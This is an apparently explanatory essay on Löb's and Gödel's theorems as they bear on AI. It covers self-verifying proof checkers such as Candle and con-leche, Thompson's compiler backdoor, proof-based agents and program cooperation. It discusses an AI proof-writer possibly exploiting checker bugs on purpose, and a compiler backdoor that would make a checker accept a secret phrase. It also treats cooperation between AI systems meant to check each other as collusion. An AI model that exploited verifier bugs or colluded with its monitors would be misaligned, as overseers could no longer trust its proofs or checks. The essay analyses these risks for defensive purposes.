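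The second case arises when A(n) is "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1". If n is not the code of such a proof, the system can prove A(n) by a finite check. If n is the code of such a proof, the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including A(n). The system can carry out this argument itself and conclude that it can prove A(n) for every n. But it cannot conclude that A(n) is true for every n, because that would prove its own consistency.

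Weaver's own solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that a reasoner has a perfect justification for asserting. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. It has no axiom stating that assertible statements are true, because that would bring back a contradiction. The machine's designer would have to decide that an assertible statement is good enough to act on.

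Löb's argument also works if □P means "I know P" or "I believe P" rather than "P is formally provable", provided that the three conditions hold and the reasoner can form sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses this to criticise the standard logics of knowledge and belief. In the most popular logic of knowledge, the agent knows that everything it knows is true. If such an agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, including the false ones. Real people probably escape this result because they do not meet the conditions. For example, they often believe P and "if P then Q" without concluding Q.

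### Consistency proofs that remain possible

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is consistent by constructing the whole numbers as sets and showing that PA's axioms are true of them. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, and anyone who doubts ZFC is unlikely to be reassured by a proof in a still stronger system. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that Gödel's theorem concerns only what a system can derive. People may still have a conclusive argument from outside the system that it is consistent.

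Logicians also prove relative consistency, meaning that if one system is consistent, then so is another. They usually do this by translating proofs in the second system into proofs in the first, so that a contradiction in the second would produce a contradiction in the first. Gödel showed in this way that adding the axiom of choice to ZF cannot introduce a contradiction. A weak system of arithmetic is enough to check his argument, but the argument doesn't show that ZF itself is consistent.

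Some weak theories prove their own consistency. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020), Dan Willard describes systems with an axiom stating that the system itself is consistent. Adding an axiom like this to PA would make it inconsistent, because the enlarged system would prove its own consistency. Willard's systems avoid this by not assuming that every two numbers have a product, though they can still express that 3 times 4 is 12. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard notes that two of these results would fail if the systems did assume it. The systems also define consistency in terms of a style of proof called semantic tableaux.

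Willard showed that such an axiom can be added without introducing a contradiction. The axiom is not evidence that the system is consistent, because the system assumes it rather than deriving it. A system that cannot prove that every two numbers have a product would also be an awkward basis for verifying ordinary software.

### Artemov's proposal

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA can prove its own consistency and that people have misread Gödel's theorem for nearly a century. He accepts the theorem, which concerns the single sentence "for every x, x is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1". But he thinks consistency is better expressed by an infinite list, or scheme, of statements: 0 is not the code number of such a proof, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on.

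This is because PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers but also of larger collections that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers. In those collections, "for every x" covers the extra numbers too. No real proof has a non-standard code, so Artemov concludes that the single sentence states more than consistency does.

To prove the list, Artemov requires a selector, which is an algorithm that produces a PA proof of the nth statement for any n, together with a PA proof that the selector always succeeds. His selector takes a derivation d and proceeds as follows:

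1. It finds the complexity of the most complex formula in d.
2. It writes a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. (PA cannot define truth for all of its formulas at once, but it can do so for each level.)
3. It proves that the axioms used in d are true and that each rule leads from true formulas to true ones, so every line of d is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d is not a proof of it.

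Truth works here like a loop invariant.

Artemov first published the idea in 2019. Heck (2019) pointed out in *Provability of Consistency* that the definition of truth changes with the complexity of the derivation, so the argument is a recipe for infinitely many proofs. The PA proof that the selector always succeeds answers this objection because it is a single finite proof. But it proves that the recipe works for every n, and concluding from this that no n is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 requires a reflection principle that PA lacks.

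Heck also showed that a similar notion of consistency is too easy to satisfy. By the two-case argument above, weak arithmetic can prove that even PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 proves every statement on its list. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that this was not his proposal. He excludes such proofs by requiring a genuine informal argument behind the formal one. Applying that requirement takes human judgement, but he notes that so does deciding which formula expresses consistency in the usual reading of Gödel's theorem.

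Gadsby takes no side, but proves a result that makes the achievement look smaller. A system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivial. (Gadsby's general method produces selectors of the kind that Artemov excludes, so the result does not capture everything that he asks for.)

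Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to ZF and concludes that selector proofs provide neither the single consistency sentence nor a reflection principle. This matters for Artemov's claim that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. A selector can show that a given text is not a proof of 0 = 1, but so can an ordinary proof checker. Weaver's machine still could not infer A from □A. Weaver's example of a system that can prove every A(n) but not the general statement uses the same list of statements that Artemov takes to express consistency.

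### Do the theorems limit machines but not people?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a version based on the second theorem. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person's mathematical reasoning is mechanical, some formal system F proves exactly the statements about numbers that the person can come to know.
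2. F is consistent.
3. F cannot prove that F is consistent.
4. The person can know that F is consistent.
5. Therefore the person knows something that F cannot prove, and the reasoning is not mechanical.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Lucas says that being an instance of a formal system is part of a machine's nature. But a computer can also guess, make mistakes and retract them. A language model's arithmetic follows fixed rules, but the model sometimes contradicts itself, so its assertions are not the theorems of a consistent system. One could count only the statements that a person or machine would still assert after unlimited checking, but it is unclear which statements those are for either.

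The premise that F is consistent is also open to doubt, because people contradict themselves. Lucas replied that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them when they notice, but a machine can do this too.

That F cannot prove its own consistency is Gödel's theorem, and it is correct if F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic.

The argument wrongly assumes that the person can know that F is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove that much itself. People do have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent, but a machine can use the same reasons by working in ZFC. F is also very different from PA, because it would have to contain everything the person could ever know about numbers. Someone shown a full description of F might have no idea whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed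 out in 1967 that a person might be such a machine without being able to find out which one. People cannot prove their own consistency either, so the theorem gives them no advantage over a machine.

Penrose's later version of the argument is meant to avoid the need to inspect F. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. Suppose I am F. I know I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, the system that adds the assumption "I am F" to F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But F′ was supposed to include everything I can know on that assumption, so I am not F.

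The argument depends on the premise "I know that I am sound". By Löb's theorem, no consistent reasoner that meets the three conditions can know this about itself. A defender could answer that people are not reasoners of that kind, but this assumes the difference between people and machines that the argument was meant to establish.

C. H. Whiteley offered a simpler reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists among the main objections. Whiteley's example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind from other people.

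Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or no human mind could ever solve some problems about whole numbers, but his theorems do not settle which of these is true.

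## Proof checkers that have been proved correct

A proof checker is a program, so people can verify it with a proof assistant, even the one it belongs to. To call a checker correct is to make three separate claims:

- *Its code follows the rules of the logic.* The bug behind the Collatz disproof broke this claim, because Lean's official checker skipped expressions that it should have examined.
- *The rules are consistent.* No series of valid steps leads to a contradiction.
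- *The compiled program behaves like the code.* The overflow in Lean's reference counts broke this claim.

Gödel's second theorem limits only proofs of consistency. A system can still prove claims about what its own checker's code and compiled program do. To prove consistency as well, one has to work in a stronger system, leave out some of the rules, or add an assumption.

### HOL Light, Milawa and Candle

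In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a version of HOL Light's own logic, higher-order logic (HOL). He first left out the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite collection exists, and proved the remaining rules consistent without any new assumption. He also verified the logic with that axiom included, by adding an assumption to HOL Light about a very large universe of sets.

Harrison's proof did not cover the rules for defining new constants, which could easily allow a contradiction. For example, if a checker accepted c = c + 1 as the definition of a number c, subtracting c from both sides would give 0 = 1.

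Jared Davis's proof assistant Milawa, from 2009, can replace its own checker. It starts with a small, simple checker and switches to a more powerful one only when given a proof that the old checker could also prove everything the new one accepts. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the proof only compares the two checkers and does not have to show that what they prove is true. In 2014, Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's original logic is sound and that Milawa's 1,700 lines of Lisp follow that logic. They combined this with a proof about the machine code that runs the Lisp. They could prove Milawa's logic consistent in HOL4 because HOL4's logic is stronger.

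Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, first published in 2014, extended Harrison's work to definitions, using HOL4, a close relative of HOL Light. To show that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent, they built a model, a collection of objects for which the axioms are true. The objects are whole numbers, each standing for a set. The number n is a member of m if the digit for 2ⁿ is 1 when m is written in binary. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it stands for the set whose members are 0 and 2. Every number has finitely many 1s, so every set in the model is finite. The rules prove only statements that are true in the model, and 0 = 1 is false there, so the rules can't prove 0 = 1.

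A model of full HOL needs an infinite set. Kumar and colleagues could not prove in HOL that such a model exists, so they stated its existence as an assumption wherever they needed it.

They also wrote the checker as functions that closely follow HOL Light's code, and proved that these functions produce only theorems the rules allow. Substitution was one of the hardest parts. In "some y is greater than x", carelessly replacing x with y gives "some y is greater than y", which is false, so the checker has to rename the original y first. A tool then translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a formal semantics, and proved that the translation preserved their behaviour.

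Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues completed the work with Candle, which they published in 2022. Candle is a full proof assistant modelled on HOL Light, and it uses CakeML's verified compiler. A proof in HOL4 shows that every theorem that Candle's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. Users still have to trust HOL4, the proof's assumption about sets, and its model of the processor.

The extra assumption can be about computation instead of sets. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Rocq to verify a checker for most of Rocq's logic, assuming that computations in the logic always finish. This implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove the assumption unless the logic is inconsistent.

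### Proving "if P is provable, then P"

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), used the work on HOL to obtain a reflection principle in HOL4. They distinguish "outer HOL", the logic in which HOL4 does its proofs, from "inner HOL", the copy of HOL that HOL4 reasons about. For a statement P, the argument has four steps:

1. Assume that a large enough collection of sets exists, and use it to build a model of inner HOL.
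2. Prove that P means the same in this model as it does in outer HOL.
3. By the theorem that HOL's rules preserve truth, if inner HOL proves P, then P is true in the model.
4. Since P has the same meaning in both places, P is true in outer HOL.

The second step needs a new proof for each P, because users can define their own types and constants. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code to generate these proofs automatically. The method works for any P that does not refer to the assumed collection of sets. According to *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, building the system exposed difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types.

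The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size larger than that of the whole numbers. Collecting all the subsets of a smaller set never produces a set of this size, and neither does combining smaller sets if there are fewer of them than the cardinal. Set theorists often study this assumption, and ZFC cannot prove it if ZFC is consistent. It is stronger than a model of HOL requires, but Fallenstein and Kumar chose it because it is familiar.

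Some extra assumption is unavoidable. The method also works when P is 0 = 1, in which case the reflection principle amounts to the consistency of inner HOL. If outer HOL could prove that consistency without assuming anything that inner HOL lacks, HOL would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if HOL is consistent.

So the proof of P inside inner HOL cannot use the inaccessible cardinal. One can add an inaccessible cardinal to inner HOL, but outer HOL then needs two. In general, outer HOL needs n + 1 inaccessible cardinals to show that whatever inner HOL proves from n of them is true. Fallenstein and Kumar intended this hierarchy for programs that replace themselves with new versions.

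They also proved a stronger form of the principle, which covers a statement A(n) about every number n at once. Once it is proved in outer HOL that inner HOL proves every A(n), it therefore follows in outer HOL that every A(n) is true. Weaver's machine could not make this inference. Outer HOL still can't make it for proofs that use outer HOL's own extra assumption.

### con-leche and con-ron

Mario Carneiro's lean4lean was the first attempt to do something similar for all of Lean 4. *Lean4Lean* describes a checker written in Lean and the beginnings of a formal account of Lean's logic, which Carneiro planned to use to justify future changes to the official checker. The proof that the checker is correct is unfinished, but de Moura expects it to be complete within months of October 2026. Because lean4lean closely follows the official checker's C++ code, a complete proof would have exposed the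 Collatz bug.

Con-leche, released in October 2026, was the first Lean checker with a finished proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models Fable and Opus wrote both the program, in Lean, and the proof, and de Moura says Breitner supervised them heavily. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Since 0 = 1 is false in every such model, con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

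The model follows one that Carneiro worked out for Lean's logic. His version requires ZFC and, for each whole number n, the assumption that there are n inaccessible cardinals. The proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, so it is compatible with Gödel's theorem in the same way as the work on HOL.

A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, much as a program that returns an empty list satisfies a weak specification for sorting. Tests have to show that con-leche accepts valid proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena gives each checker 150 valid files and 97 invalid ones. These were some of the results in late November 2026:

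| Checker | Language | Processor time for Mathlib | Wrong verdicts | Files declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 1.1 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.6 minutes | 0 | 9 |
| con-leche | Lean | 17.0 minutes | 0 | 9 |
| Official checker | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 7 valid files rejected | 0 |

(The Arena calculates processor time from the number of instructions, so it does not reflect the time saved by running several threads at once.)

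A checker declines a file when it does not support something the file uses. Declining is safe but can be inconvenient, and one of the files con-leche declined was a large, valid project. Con-leche did accept all of Mathlib, executing about half as many instructions as the official checker. In October, when it executed 69% as many, de Moura reported that the check took about 100 seconds with eight threads. So the proof did not make con-leche slower than the official checker, although nano-lean is much faster than either.

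Con-leche's proof is about its Lean code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the compiled program accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and does not use Lean's runtime. He converted the Rust code into Lean with Aeneas, one of the tools that Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe for this purpose, and then proved in Lean that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura recommends running both versions, because a single compiler or runtime bug is unlikely to affect them in the same way.

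### Is the argument circular?

The official Lean checker checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If the official checker accepts some invalid proofs, this proof could be one of them.

The proof about con-leche is meant to rule out programming mistakes, and it can do that if Lean's rules are consistent and the official checker applied them correctly to this one proof. It cannot show that the rules are consistent, because one could also prove con-leche consistent from inconsistent rules. The reasons to believe the rules are consistent come mainly from Carneiro's model and mathematicians' experience with set theory.

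A bug in the official checker would affect the argument only if the proof depended on that bug. This is unlikely to happen by accident. The false Collatz proof, for example, needed metaprogramming. But an AI wrote con-leche's proof, and it could have exploited a bug deliberately. If someone finds a new bug, the developers can fix it and check the proof again. If the proof then fails, con-leche loses its guarantee until someone repairs the proof, even though its code might still be correct.

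Other checkers can also check the proof. The Arena includes a large test file named "con-leche", which presumably contains the program and its proof. Of the 36 checkers and variants in the November table, 27 accepted the file, including the official checker, nanoda, lean4lean and kiota, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as a Rust checker written from scratch. Two checkers rejected it, but both also reject many other valid files. Con-leche's own acceptance of the file is weak evidence.

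These checks don't rule out a mistake shared by all the checkers that accept a proof, or a proof that exploits a different bug in each checker, as the Collatz disproof did with two of them.

Even so, con-leche reduces how much people have to trust the official checker. They need the official checker to be right about one fixed proof, rather than about every new proof, including those from AI systems that may have searched for its bugs. Other programs have checked that fixed proof, and experts can study it for as long as they like. The argument would be circular if con-leche's own approval were the only reason to trust con-leche.

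### Thompson's compiler

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a program can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. His example was a C compiler that was itself written in C. Suppose an attacker changes it to work like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program: add a secret password
    if source is this compiler: add these two lines
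    translate source into machine code
```

The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes the two added lines from the source code. Anyone who then reads the source sees no sign of the attack, but the existing compiled version puts the two lines back when it compiles that source. The trick uses self-reference, because the compiler has to insert a copy of its own added text, like the Python program that reconstructs its text from a template.

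A compromised Lean compiler could do the same to con-leche, for example by making it accept any file that contains a secret phrase. Con-leche's source code would be unchanged and the proof about it would still be valid. A proof about source code cannot rule out this attack, because the attack happens during compilation.

One defence is to compile by independent routes. David Wheeler developed a method for checking a suspect compiler:

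1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, byte for byte, with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

The program from the first step may contain different instructions from the suspect compiler, but if neither has been tampered with, they should produce identical output. This requires the compiler to always give the same output for the same input. If the outputs match, an attacker could have escaped detection only by compromising the unrelated compiler in a compatible way.

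Running both con-leche and con-ron offers similar protection, but Lean's standard tools and the usual Rust compiler both use LLVM to produce machine code, so a backdoor in LLVM could affect both checkers. The Arena also tests con-agua, a checker written in x86-64 assembly that seems to be related to con-leche, since it declines the same files. Assembly needs only a simple translation into machine code, but someone would have to prove that the assembly version is correct too.

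The other defence is to prove something about the machine code itself, as the Milawa and Candle projects did. The CakeML team had HOL4 run the CakeML compiler on the compiler's own source code, one logical step at a time. This produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code is correct. The translation used no ordinary compiler, so none could have inserted a backdoor. De Moura says Lean's developers also want to verify parts of their compiler.

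HOL4 is a compiled program, and a compromised copy could accept a false theorem about Candle. Checking the proof with separately built software makes this less likely. The operating system could also alter Candle's machine code while loading it, or the processor could run the code incorrectly. Thompson warned that backdoors are harder to detect at lower levels, and that one in microcode, the built-in instructions that control the processor, would be almost impossible to find.

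## Agents that prove facts about their own decisions

Proving a fact about a checker's code does not change the code, but an agent that proves what it is about to do can react to the proof, for example by doing something else.

### Predicting one's own choice

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a game in which a player chooses between two boxes. Before each round, a predictor that has read the player's source code predicts which box the player will take. It puts $3 in the other box and sets the predicted box to lose the player $1. If the predictor is always right, the player loses $1 every round.

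Suppose the player tries to win by running the same prediction on its own code:

```
Player:
    p = forecast(Player)
    if p = "box A": choose box B
    else: choose box A
```

The player does the opposite of whatever is forecast, so the forecast is always wrong. This is Turing's argument applied to the choice of boxes instead of halting. No agent can therefore both compute a correct forecast of its choice beforehand and be disposed to do the opposite of what it forecasts.

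Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that whoever announces forecasts to an agent that goes along with them can control the agent if several forecasts would each come true once announced, by choosing which one to announce.

Running time is another obstacle. An agent can't simulate its whole decision step by step as part of making it. If the decision takes T steps, the simulation takes at least T, and using the result takes at least one more, so the decision would take more than T steps, which is a contradiction. A proof can sometimes avoid this problem. If a program always ends with "return 10", a short proof can show what it will return without simulating the earlier steps.

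Some agents have no such shortcut. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes AntiBot, a program that chooses between two actions, C and D. It searches every proof of up to k symbols for one showing that it will take D. If it finds one, it takes C, and otherwise it takes D. In a sound system the search must fail, because success would make the proved statement false. AntiBot therefore takes D. The system can prove this too, but only with more than k symbols, so AntiBot can't find the proof.

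### Five dollars or ten

A proof-based agent chooses by searching for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get this payoff". A standard test offers it a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the bill it takes and U its payoff, which equals the value of the bill. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works like this:

```
Agent:
    for a limited time, look for proofs of statements of the form
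        "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
    if one has x > y: take the 5
    else: take the 10
```

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, even though one would expect it to find no proof that favours the five and so to take the ten. To see why it takes the five, let S be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
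2. Then U = 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half of S is also true, because its condition, A = 10, is false.
4. The proof system can derive all this from the agent's code, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

(Because the agent's search is limited, steps 4 and 5 strictly need the bounded version of Löb's theorem described below.)

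Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though every step is valid and S is true. The agent misuses S by treating "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten, when the statement is true only because the agent doesn't take it. A better proof checker or more time to think would not help.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to have the agent search for short proofs first and act on whatever they show about the payoffs. In this example the agent then takes the ten, because the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the rule for U. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the world computes the same payoffs in a more complicated way, a proof of the true payoffs has to work through the complication, while a spurious proof can bypass it and so may come first.

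Another repair is the "chicken rule", which a commenter mentions in a LessWrong discussion, *question issue with the 5 10 problem*. Before the agent considers payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. For example, if it proves that it will take the five, it takes the ten.

This rule blocks the spurious proof. The system can easily prove that taking the ten gives U = 10. Together with S, this implies that the agent does not take the ten, since U can't be both 0 and 10. But if the agent found a proof that it would not take the ten, it would take the ten, making the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system. So the second search can't find a proof of S, provided that the first search allows slightly longer proofs.

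A drawback of this rule is that the agent can never prove its own choice in advance. The rule is also dangerous if the proof system is unsound. A bug like those in Lean's checker could let the agent "prove" that it will not take a disastrous action, and the rule would then make it take that action.

A similar rule for agents that use probabilities is to take a different action whenever the agent is too sure of its choice. The agent then tries every action occasionally and can learn what each one leads to. However, it sometimes takes bad actions as a result, and an action may have different results when it is a rare surprise than when it is a regular policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. One unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would see a regular policy of stealing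 in the code and reject the applicant.

The agent could also avoid relying on claims about actions it rejects by going through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and taking the first action it can prove leads to the payoff it is checking. It would start with 10. A sound proof system can't lead it to act on "if A = 5 then U = 10", because the agent would then take the five and get only 5. "If A = 10 then U = 10" is easy to prove, so it takes the ten. But when the proof for the best payoff is too long to find, this agent takes an action with a lower payoff.

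### Two programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem leads to a bad choice in the five-and-ten problem, but it can also lead to a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

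When the players are programs that can read each other's source code, a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself, but adding a single comment to one copy ends the cooperation. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a fix that gives each program a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the chain of simulations ends.

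Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

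| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | The first FairBot's code |
| 2 | □A → B | The second FairBot's code |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem |

So both FairBots find a proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this. As in the five-and-ten problem, a proof of the statement would make the agents act so that the statement is true, but here both players want the result.

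The outcome depends on which proof a program looks for. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues' results show that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection exchanged.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system. However, it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 3 by defecting.

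Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA is too weak for this second proof when the opponent is FairBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA never proves the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove this, because it would imply that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

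FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means their actions depend only on what can be proved about how an opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler agents. Spurious proofs do not mislead FairBot, because it acts on a statement about its opponent and never compares its own possible actions. Provability logic determines what any two modal agents do when they meet, and Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results.

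These advantages come with limitations. Modal agents treat provably equivalent programs alike, so none of them can recognise an exact copy of itself. No modal agent is best against every opponent, because for any two modal agents that ever act differently, some third agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The agents in the 2014 proofs search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do.

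### Cooperation with limited proofs

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that the result still holds when FairBot searches only proofs of up to k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do. All of them answered incorrectly at first or gave an invalid argument, and most expected both searches to end without finding a proof.

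The bounded theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of up to f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, p(k) is "both cooperate when the limit is k", and f(k) is k.

The theorem has several requirements:

- The proof system can describe every computable function and use abbreviations.
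- It can write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does.
- It can reason about its own proofs cheaply enough. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system needs some number E(n) of characters to prove that such a proof exists. The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c.

These conditions explain why the searches find a proof before reaching the length limit. The system proves the general argument once, for all k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. For large k, the proof of cooperation is therefore far shorter than the limit, and it doesn't have to retrace either program's search. The theorem does not specify how large k has to be.

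Critch also extended the result to pairs of different programs. They cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, provided that both limits on proof length are large enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code.

Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(n) to be roughly proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for one specific system, and showed that this is enough. Their Lean formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by Claude agents. It also corrected a published example about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Once its limit is large enough, this program defects against everyone. A proof that it defects would make its "if" statement true, just as the agent's refusal of the ten made S true. The published example had it cooperating with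 a program that always cooperates.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt. If both of its searches have the same limit, nobody knows whether it cooperates with itself. To cooperate, it would have to prove that another search of the same length fails, and the AntiBot example shows that such a proof can be too long to find. The problem is related to the open question of whether a system can prove in about n symbols that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction.

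Even the bounded searches take too long to run in practice, so instead of running the programs, Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do.

Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that have only partial information about their opponents, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They simulated populations in which the more successful of eight programs spread. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that they faced a suitable opponent. Every simulated population then ended in defection at an information level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. The researchers see this partly as a warning, because cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other is collusion.

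### Language models that read each other's code

Ordinary programs have had little success at analysing their opponents. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models can read code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the programs had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2% when every name was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

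This shows skill at reading programs, but it is far from proof. A version of FairBot that relied on such predictions would sometimes cooperate with opponents that defect. The task was also easier than FairBot's, because running the program for ten rounds would give the answer, and the opponent's behavior did not depend on the prediction.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. In each stage, the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or of a coin-collecting game. The agents could then read each other's code and write new programs. Each program also received its opponent's current code while running.

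The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. But the agents themselves still paid attention to their opponents' code. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Agents told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents.

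Cooperation in this experiment doesn't need anything like Löb's theorem, because a program that can punish defection in the next round doesn't have to prove anything about its opponent beforehand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and the models are now old, so the experiment provides little evidence about what current models could prove.

Glass's own experiment comes closer to FairBot's situation, although the strategies were in plain English. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to share a sum of money or take it all. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies. One of them, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror was paired with itself, sharing and taking were both consistent with its rule, and Claude decided that it would share. In Claude's judgments, Mirror also treated every other strategy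 as that strategy treated it.

Two FairBots also cooperate, but Löb's theorem guarantees that they will. Mirror's rule doesn't guarantee cooperation, so Claude had to make a judgement, and another model could reasonably have decided that Mirror would take. Glass considers judgement more robust than proof because a model can recognise a cooperative strategy whatever its wording, while a proof-based approach can fail when programs behave alike but differ in their text. That criticism applies more to programs that look for exact copies than to FairBot, which cooperates with many differently written programs. Glass acknowledges that a model can misjudge cooperative strategies.

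An agent could combine the two approaches by having a language model look for a proof that the opponent cooperates and a proof checker check it. The Claude agents that worked with Duclaux and colleagues did something similar when they wrote Lean proofs about how pairs of programs would act. But those programs were short and had exact definitions. For a player that consults a language model before each move, the only exact definition is the model's weights and the code that runs them.

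## Whether proof can justify trust in a successor

When an AI agent builds a successor, it hands over future decisions. Tests can't cover all of those decisions, but a proof might. Designs for agents that rewrite themselves only after finding such a proof go back to 2003, but Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle to them.

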